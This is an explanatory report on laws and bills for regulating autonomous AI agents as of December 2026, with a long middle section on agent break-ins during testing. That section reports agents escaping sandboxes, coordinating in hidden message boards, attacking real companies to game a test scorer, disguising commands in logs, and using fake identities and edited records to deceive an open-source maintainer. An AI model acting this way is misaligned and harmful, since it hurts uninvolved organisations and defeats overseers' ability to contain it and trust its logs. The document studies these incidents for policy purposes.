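# Regulating autonomous AI agents before they cause cyber or other catastrophic harm

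## Terms, and the laws in force or proposed in December 2026

The regulation of autonomous AI agents consists of laws and policies meant to prevent severe harm from AI systems that can act on their own, chiefly large-scale hacking, mass deaths and the loss of human control over the systems. Most of it is recent. California enacted the first US statute on catastrophic risk from AI in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed within ten months. The European Union has applied rules to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Congress has passed nothing comparable, though members of both parties have proposed bills, particularly since OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

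### Agents, frontier models, zero-days and sandboxes

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, with little human direction, by using tools such as a browser or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). A chatbot returns text, and nothing further happens until a person acts on it. With an agent, a person sets a goal and the underlying model writes an action, such as a command to list the files on a server. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result to the model, which writes the next action. This loop repeats, sometimes for hours, until the task is finished or someone stops it. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, described a move from "AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions" in a statement reproduced in PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

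The same model can power both a chatbot and an agent. The two differ in the tools and permissions that a developer or customer connects to the model. This complicates the law, because the main statutes regulate models and their developers and have no separate category for agents. For example, the definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) refer to autonomy only when describing the conduct that counts towards a catastrophe. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a pending bill, comes closer to covering agents. Its sponsor's text of 13 July 2026 defines an "artificial intelligence system" to include any software or tool that operates autonomously using AI.

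A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The models that fit this description change every few months, so legislators define the term by something measurable. California, New York and Illinois use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Other laws and bills use a different threshold or measure.

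A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so called because the software's maker has had zero days to prepare a fix. An attacker who finds one can get into even fully updated systems, so a model that finds zero-days quickly is valuable to both attackers and defenders.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to isolate a system under test from other systems. Developers use sandboxes to measure dangerous abilities such as hacking. The isolation depends on software, which can have flaws. In July 2026, Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had that week broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never meant to touch. Her statement appears in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

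### Three sources of danger

A person can use an agent to carry out a criminal attack, such as breaking into a hospital's network and demanding a ransom. In such cases the agent does what its user wants. Agents add to this old danger because one attacker can run many at once and attempt intrusions that would otherwise take a team of specialists. Developers can respond by training models to refuse, checking who gets access and watching accounts for signs of abuse. If those measures fail, there is still a person to prosecute.

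An agent can also exceed its instructions when its user has an innocent aim. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to get a failing program to run. The agent finds a colleague's password in a file and uses it to alter a system the engineer has no authority to change. Narrow permissions, or a rule that a human must approve risky steps, might have prevented this break-in, but screening users for bad intent would not have, because nobody planned it.

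Escape from control goes further and means that the developer or user tries to restrain the agent but cannot, because it has disabled its monitoring, concealed its activity or copied itself to other machines. Copying is a particular worry because a model consists of its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Any person or program with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and the developer's off switch does not work on a copy running on someone else's servers.

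Legislators divide the field somewhat differently. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk lists three routes: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or crime-like conduct by a model without meaningful human oversight; and a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control. These roughly match the three dangers, but the second route also covers some deliberate misuse, because a person can launch an unsupervised attack on purpose. The Kill Switch bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" much more broadly, to include any pursuit, outside testing, of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Its examples range from disobeying an instruction in a high-stakes setting to subverting a shutdown mechanism. An agent that rewrites its own safety restrictions to finish an assigned job could fall within that wording before anyone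 has tried and failed to switch it off.

Forward-looking rules impose duties because of harm a system could cause. For example, they can require a developer to publish a safety plan even if its models have never hurt anyone. Criminal law and liability mostly act after an injury, to punish or to compensate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a pending liability bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act of Sens. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, which would create grounds to sue the operators and developers of agents over hacking incidents. The prospect of a lawsuit also deters harm in advance, but less so where the damage could exceed what the defendant could pay.

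### The main laws and proposals

The instruments in the table differ in legal force. The three state acts bind companies, and each state's attorney general can sue for penalties. An executive order directs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. A bill has no legal force until it becomes law. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, so a company that declines to sign the code must show by other means that it complies with the act.

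| Instrument | Date | Status in early December 2026 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | Signature: 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Public safety plans and incident reports from developers of frontier models |
| New York RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) | Signature: 19 December 2025 | Enacted; due to take effect 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with faster reporting and a dedicated state office |
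| Illinois SB 315 (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) | Signature: 6 July 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits |
| EU AI Act | Adoption: 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 | Risk-based regulation of AI, with extra safety duties for the most advanced models |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Publication: 10 July 2025 | Voluntary; in use | Detailed guidance on how to meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models |
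| US Executive Order 14409 | 2026 | In effect | Federal policy on "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduction: 23 July 2026 | Pending in the House; revision under way | National rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier developers |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduction: 23 July 2026 | Pending in the House | A duty to keep powerful systems stoppable, and federal power to order a shutdown |
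| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Press reports: September 2026 | No published text; talks at a standstill by 29 September | A duty of care for developers and federal power to block unsafe models |

Of the three state laws, only California's is in force in December 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and set up a working group, whose recommendations guided the drafting of SB 53. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amend it to more closely match California's law. The agreed changes removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois borrowed heavily from the two earlier laws but was the first state to mandate independent safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes.

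The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From that date, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency. The duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an outside auditor do not begin until 1 January 2028.

In Europe, thirteen independent experts wrote the Code of Practice with contributions from nearly 1,000 companies, academics and other parties. Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and as of January 2026 Meta was the most prominent company to have declined to sign.

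The FRONTIER Act has the most developed legislative history of the federal proposals. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that its sponsors split up the draft because, filed whole, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined package could reach the House floor in December. By the start of December, Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to the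 changes. She may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Rep. Ted Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, according to congressional records. His office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the kill switch bill as a response to increasingly advanced frontier models and autonomous "agentic" systems.

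The terms of the Senate draft are less clear, because its negotiators have not published a text. They are John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Outsiders know the terms only through unnamed aides, a lobbyist and others close to the talks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The central duty was still unsettled in mid-September. Developers would have to show that they take reasonable precautions, but Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Two weeks later Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026,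 *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Two other bills are borderline entries in this list. On 9 September 2026, Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, to develop ways to discover and control AI agents. The same month, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their bill would forbid companies to release superintelligent AI and would halt work on advanced AI until the federal government has an agency to protect the public.

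### The political position after the midterms

The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed lapse when it ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors must introduce them again.

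Trump will still hold the veto, and he opposes mandatory rules. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also said that existing powers are enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which Reuters took to mean that he would not sign a bill with new rules. He prefers what he calls "self-policing". That same month he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord that did not rule out later regulation but relied largely on voluntary steps such as safety audits, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

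Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. On the reported margins, Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans are open to legislation, though that is far from a promise to vote against the president. Moran is to co-chair a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, and Cruz said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that he hopes the two parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

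Democrats have not settled on a bill of their own either. As of 4 December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation. Proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a kill switch. Lawmakers also disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws and who should write it. Sen. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a select committee on AI, while some incoming House committee chairs have lobbied against a similar panel in their chamber to protect their own jurisdictions.

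Lau and colleagues observe that the states may move faster. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states.

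## Break-ins carried out by AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Between November 2025 and October 2026, public reports of hacking by AI agents, which had described attacks directed by people, grew to include break-ins that nobody had ordered. Nearly all of the unordered break-ins happened while a developer or evaluator was training or testing a model, often with its usual safeguards reduced. The victims lost passwords, source code and some private data, and some learned of the break-in only when the developer told them weeks or months later. No account of these cases reports a death, physical damage or the failure of an essential service.

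### Attacks under human direction, and Claude Mythos Preview

Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in an espionage campaign that became public in November 2025. Claude carried out most of the operations autonomously, but people still directed and oversaw it (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*). The campaign was therefore a case of deliberate misuse.

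In May 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported another human-directed case. It had found a zero-day exploit (code that takes advantage of a previously unknown software flaw) that it believed AI had developed. The exploit was apparently intended for a "mass exploitation event" (Gülen, 2026, *Google detects AI-assisted cyber exploit before mass attack*). This is the closest recorded case to a mass attack, but Google had evidence only of the tool and its purpose, and detecting it may have prevented its use.

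In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and released it only to a limited group for testing. In one test a simulated user told the model to break out of its sandbox, and it did. Covino and colleagues stress that the model was following an explicit instruction and did not go on to hack a third party.

SiliconANGLE (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that members of a private online forum got into Mythos, despite its restricted release, on the day of the announcement. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for hacking, and Anthropic said it saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor. Nobody reported any damage, but the security of a limited release depends on every company with access.

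### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs the leading online repository of AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the production systems that serve its users. Covino and colleagues call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models autonomously compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish. Other cases had happened earlier but became public only later.

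The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at tasks and work with other agents. OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products to measure the most the models could do. It says those filters would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The case is therefore weak evidence about how the commercial versions behave, but OpenAI was relying on the sandbox to contain the models while the filters were off.

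The sandbox gave the agents no direct internet access. They could only download software packages through a server inside OpenAI's network, and they escaped through that server. The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on the package server. More notes follow, and the server becomes a message board. |
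| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the server. Staff find the compromise, revoke the agents' credentials, add restrictions and resume testing. |
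| 8 July | Agents exploit a different, unknown flaw in the server, get back online and build a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and shares them. |
| 11–13 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its network. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose models carried it out. |
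| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert about activity on OpenAI's own network leads staff to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they are investigating the same stolen credentials. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. |

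The intrusion involved a great many agents, which went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked machines) in under 13 hours. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days, according to an account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out a separate investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, although OpenAI had intended to keep each one isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

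No person chose the target. The agents divided up the work, and one sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but this rarely stopped them from taking part. One agent paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

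The agents broke in to cheat on the test. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that they were trying to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had more than a thousand full transcripts from OpenAI, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already obtained a correct flag by a shortcut. They had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

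Impossible or nearly impossible tasks drove much of this behaviour. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Training may also have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes an agent that had to recreate a program but exploited a flaw to copy the original, and was rewarded for success. Rewards like this make a model more likely to break rules again when permitted methods fail.

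The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI's agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters and, as Axios reported, could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

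Hugging Face detected the attack first, within days, using monitoring software that relied on AI. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July announcement that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. That is accurate but flattering to OpenAI, because its team's alert came eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and concerned their attack on OpenAI's own network.

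The August report revealed that OpenAI had received an alert on 27 June, 22 days before the one that led it to stop the tests, and that a team had seen forbidden internet access a month before that. When testing resumed, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. OpenAI now concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

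The account of the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI's own investigation. The outside investigators spent six days at the company and focused on 7 to 13 July, so they did not cover the training incidents in May or OpenAI's handling of the alerts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, though they said the report notes any important redaction.

The investigators also found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands as different ones in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The disguises were small in scale, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But a person reading those transcripts would still have seen a false record, which is a problem for anyone who relies on logs to supervise agents.

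### Tests that were open to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. All three involved a test environment from Irregular, an Israeli start-up that evaluates AI security. OpenAI, Meta and Google then disclosed break-ins during other Irregular tests.

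| Developer | Victims | Who found the break-in | Public disclosure | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic, in its review | 30 July | Stolen credentials; access to several hundred rows of live data; malicious code on 15 systems |
| OpenAI | One website | Irregular | 4 August | Access to the site's own data |
| Meta | One company | Irregular | 5 August | No details published |
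| Google | Three companies | Irregular | 18 September | None, according to Google |

A configuration error had left the internet connection open, so the models did not have to break out of a sandbox. The testers had instructed the models to attack a fictional company, but the models attacked real ones. In several cases, the fictional company's name matched a real company's. Anthropic had also told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The models used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords or using publicly exposed credentials.

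OpenAI ran the test in the Hugging Face case on its own infrastructure, and when it disclosed the Irregular incident on 4 August 2026, it described that incident as separate (OpenAI, 2026). The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) nevertheless links Irregular to the Hugging Face case as well.

The models responded differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company and continued anyway. A newer model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. The model had noted in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. A third, experimental Claude model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it found evidence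 that the target was real. Google says that its Gemini model also stopped in all three of its cases.

Anthropic says the three incidents are consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that they are isolated cases, not a controlled comparison. The developers are also describing their own products. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, after a researcher had resigned over safety concerns.

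Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for about three months, and the two victims the company could initially contact had not detected anything. Google's break-ins happened in May, but Irregular did not tell the company until late July. Google informed the victims but decided against a public announcement because, it said, the model had done no damage. The public learned of the break-ins in September from the Wall Street Journal.

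The Meta case remains the least documented. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the open connection to an error by the testing partner. Irregular said the model had neither escaped a sandbox nor done anything sophisticated, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Meta has not named the victim. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Sen. Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's containment, real-time detection and process for approving tests with reduced safeguards.

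### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident in late July. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. As in the OpenAI test, the developers' filters against hacking were off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

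In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities to press a human maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

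The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff then contained the activity within about an hour. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Such monitoring could have caught the agents sooner.

AISI does not know to what extent the agents reasoned as if the targets were real. Its instructions did not forbid the agents from contacting outside people, and errors in some tasks made those tasks look impossible to solve within the rules. Agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty tasks explain only part of the behaviour.

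### Incidents that came to light later

Some cases became public because people outside the developers investigated. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) keeps a dated log of these cases. In September, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues reported that OpenAI agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, apparently to help one another with a web research test. A week later, three of the four researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. The attack was in May, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI has acknowledged it, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

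The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own records. It found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries. The edits appear to have started on 12 May, so they had gone unreported for almost five months.

Some later cases involved government systems. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer said that since a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company had added monitoring that lets staff halt training if a model goes online without permission. The same month, Anthropic described unwanted activity by its agents without naming the websites involved. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department form. All were incomplete, and the department did not process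 them.

The public list is probably far from complete. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions across all the major AI companies, though not all were break-ins.

AISI had seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing when it published its report in August, but a minor example from everyday use emerged that month. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, describes a man who asked his AI assistant to book a gym class. The agent booked classes several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list to move him up.

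### Measured hacking ability

Developers have had to replace their hacking tests as models improved. Anthropic began in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges, and by 2026 it was testing whether models could find previously unknown flaws. Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had collectively solved 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 78%, at least once. OpenAI also cites AISI evaluations in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step hacking operations.

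Cheating can inflate these results, since an agent may get a correct flag by a shortcut, as many did in July. But tests of a single agent may understate the danger, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents on the message board achieved things together that probably none could have done alone. The Hugging Face case is in some ways better evidence than a score, because it showed that agents could find and combine unknown flaws in a real company's systems without access to the source code.

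The agents could have done far more damage with this access. They were able to alter parts of Hugging Face's computing infrastructure, but they mainly looked for ways to cheat on a test. A criminal or a hostile state could give similar agents a destructive goal, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told PolitiFact that agents could halt institutions that people rely on. He expects many more hacks, some of them serious.

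## How rules about capabilities differ from rules about content

Rules about content cover what an AI system produces, while rules about capabilities cover what it could do. Many of the AI laws in force are about content, such as fake images, unlabelled text and chatbots that pass as human. They would have done little about the break-ins of 2026, because the agents did their damage by running commands on other people's computers. The distinction is less clear for hacking, since developers try to limit a model's dangerous ability by filtering its answers.

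### Labels, hidden marks and registration

A content-focused rule applies to an output, such as a picture or a message. If the output falls short of a standard, the authorities can require a label, order its removal or impose a penalty. Some standards concern what the output says or shows, as in a ban on fake sexual images of real people. Labelling laws mostly concern the output's origin, so a true statement and a false one need the same label.

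Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is the broadest example of a rule about content. Companies that supply chatbots and agents must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. Suppliers must also put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, images, video and text. Organisations that use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For systems already on the market in August, the duty to add machine-readable marks has applied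 only since 2 December 2026.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day in August, requires a hidden "latent disclosure" in AI-generated images, video and audio. The National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) explains that the disclosure records the provider, the system and the time of creation, and that the provider must offer a free tool to check for it. The act at first covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment of 30 September removed that threshold with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). TechInformed reported when the act took effect that the civil penalty was $5,000 per violation, with each further day counting as a new violation.

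Since September 2025, China has required AI services to visibly label generated material that could confuse the public and to add a hidden label to the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for these labels and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated.

China also screens generative AI services before launch. Under interim measures from 2023, companies whose public services could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The screening focuses on what a service will tell its users. For example, a 2024 technical standard required a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones.

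*The Federal Agent Regulation Gap* (Nair, 2026), an article by an AI writer on the news site Forkast, reports that Apple obtained clearance in July for a service combining its own models with Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's search. According to the article, the Chinese clearance process treats agents as ordinary generative AI services and does not account for the risks of multi-step action.

A rule about content can impose duties before release. Chinese companies must file before they launch, and European suppliers must build their marking systems before they sell. But neither duty requires anyone to find out whether the AI system could break into a network.

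### Judging a system before it causes harm

Under a forward-looking rule, a regulator or developer must act on evidence of what a system could do, such as test results, near misses and forecasts. If a model completes a task in a test, it has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may only have used the wrong tools or given up too soon.

| | Content-focused rule | Forward-looking rule |
|---|---|---|
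| What the rule regulates | An output, or the way a system presents itself | A model or system, and how its developer handles it |
| When the duty arises | Mostly on creation, contact with a person or publication | Before release, and sometimes during training or internal deployment |
| What counts as proof | The output itself, compared with a standard | Tests, near misses and forecasts |
| Who holds the evidence | Often the recipient, a platform or the public | Mostly the developer |
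| Usual remedy | A label, removal or a fine | A safety plan, tests, limits on access, a delay or a shutdown |
| What an error costs | A lawful post removed, or a fake that deceives people | A useful model delayed, or a disaster that nobody can reverse |

Evidence is harder to get under forward-looking rules. Anyone who receives a suspicious picture can examine it, though they may not be able to prove where it came from, but an outsider needs the developer's help to examine an unreleased model. In July, Hugging Face could not tell from its own logs whose models had attacked it, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts.

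Forward-looking laws therefore often require developers to disclose information or let outsiders check their work. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called for independent testing after the Hugging Face attack, arguing in GovTech's *AI Agent’s Unauthorized Hack Fuels Calls for Stronger Safeguards* that no single firm can realistically test for every way these systems might go wrong. In September 2026, California enacted two laws on independent AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the laws as a way to stop companies from being the only judges of their own technology.

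In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) make a more general case for acting early. They argue that agents undermine regulators' usual assumption that a business can foresee and control the risks of the technology it uses, because the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the method. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the customers may not know those weaknesses. Some risks appear only when several companies' products work together. The paper concludes that supervision after the event becomes ineffective at managing risk, and that regulators need to extend their oversight to companies further up the supply chain.

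The paper examines online platforms, data protection, financial services and the EU AI Act. Applying it to mass hacking is an inference, but a reasonable one, because an intrusion can spread faster than a supervisor can investigate it. Microsoft funded the research, although the conclusion would add duties for large AI suppliers such as Microsoft.

Some critics think that talk of what AI might do excuses companies too easily. Chowdhury notes that even the most sophisticated agent does nothing until a person gives it an objective. Other AI ethicists, according to GovTech, regard the Hugging Face incident as a case of poor security and warn against describing it as the AI's own choice. These arguments are a good reason to place duties on people and companies, but they are a weaker objection to forward-looking rules in general, since a duty to secure a sandbox before a dangerous test is itself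 forward-looking.

The two kinds of rule also differ in how easily a regulator can learn from mistakes. Content moderators handle huge numbers of cases, so they can estimate how often they err. A platform can also restore a post it wrongly removed, though some content errors are permanent, as when someone sends their savings to a fraudster with a cloned voice. But a regulator who delays a model under a capability rule may never find out whether it was dangerous, because no accident happens either way.

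Suppose delaying a model costs $50 million, and an accident caused by the model would cost $1 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the accident by more than 5 percentage points, since 5% of $1 billion is $50 million. Catastrophic accidents involving AI are too rare for anyone to estimate that probability from past cases, so people who agree about both costs can still disagree about whether a rule should require the delay.

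### One attack under both kinds of rule

Suppose a criminal tells an agent to obtain a company's customer records. The agent e-mails an employee, posing as a colleague in the IT department, and links to a fake login page. When the employee enters a password, the agent uses it to enter the company's network, finds more credentials and copies the records.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent must tell the people it deals with that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. One example is an e-mail with an AI label at the top. If the supplier cannot predict whether an agent will contact people, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines are not binding, but if an agent readily poses as a human colleague, that would be evidence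 that its supplier had breached the transparency duty in the EU AI Act.

The duty to label published text would not apply, because a private e-mail to one employee is not a publication. California's requirement for hidden marks would not apply to the e-mail either, because the state's disclosure duties do not extend to text, according to the National Law Review. It would cover a voice message in which the agent imitated the employee's manager. From January 2027, another California law will forbid businesses with revenue above $500 million from passing off customer service chatbots as human, but this agent does not provide customer service.

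Even a proper label might not prevent the theft, because an employee could easily trust an e-mail that claimed to come from the company's AI help desk. A criminal can also remove the label or build an agent without one.

Labelling rules do not cover what an agent does after it tricks an employee into giving up a password. The European Commission excludes source code from the marking duty, along with output that passes only between machines. Its guidelines also exclude background communication between AI systems from the duty to inform people. These exclusions make sense for a law against deception, because no person sees the output. But an agent could therefore comply with every labelling rule while stealing from a network. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to deceive an employee.

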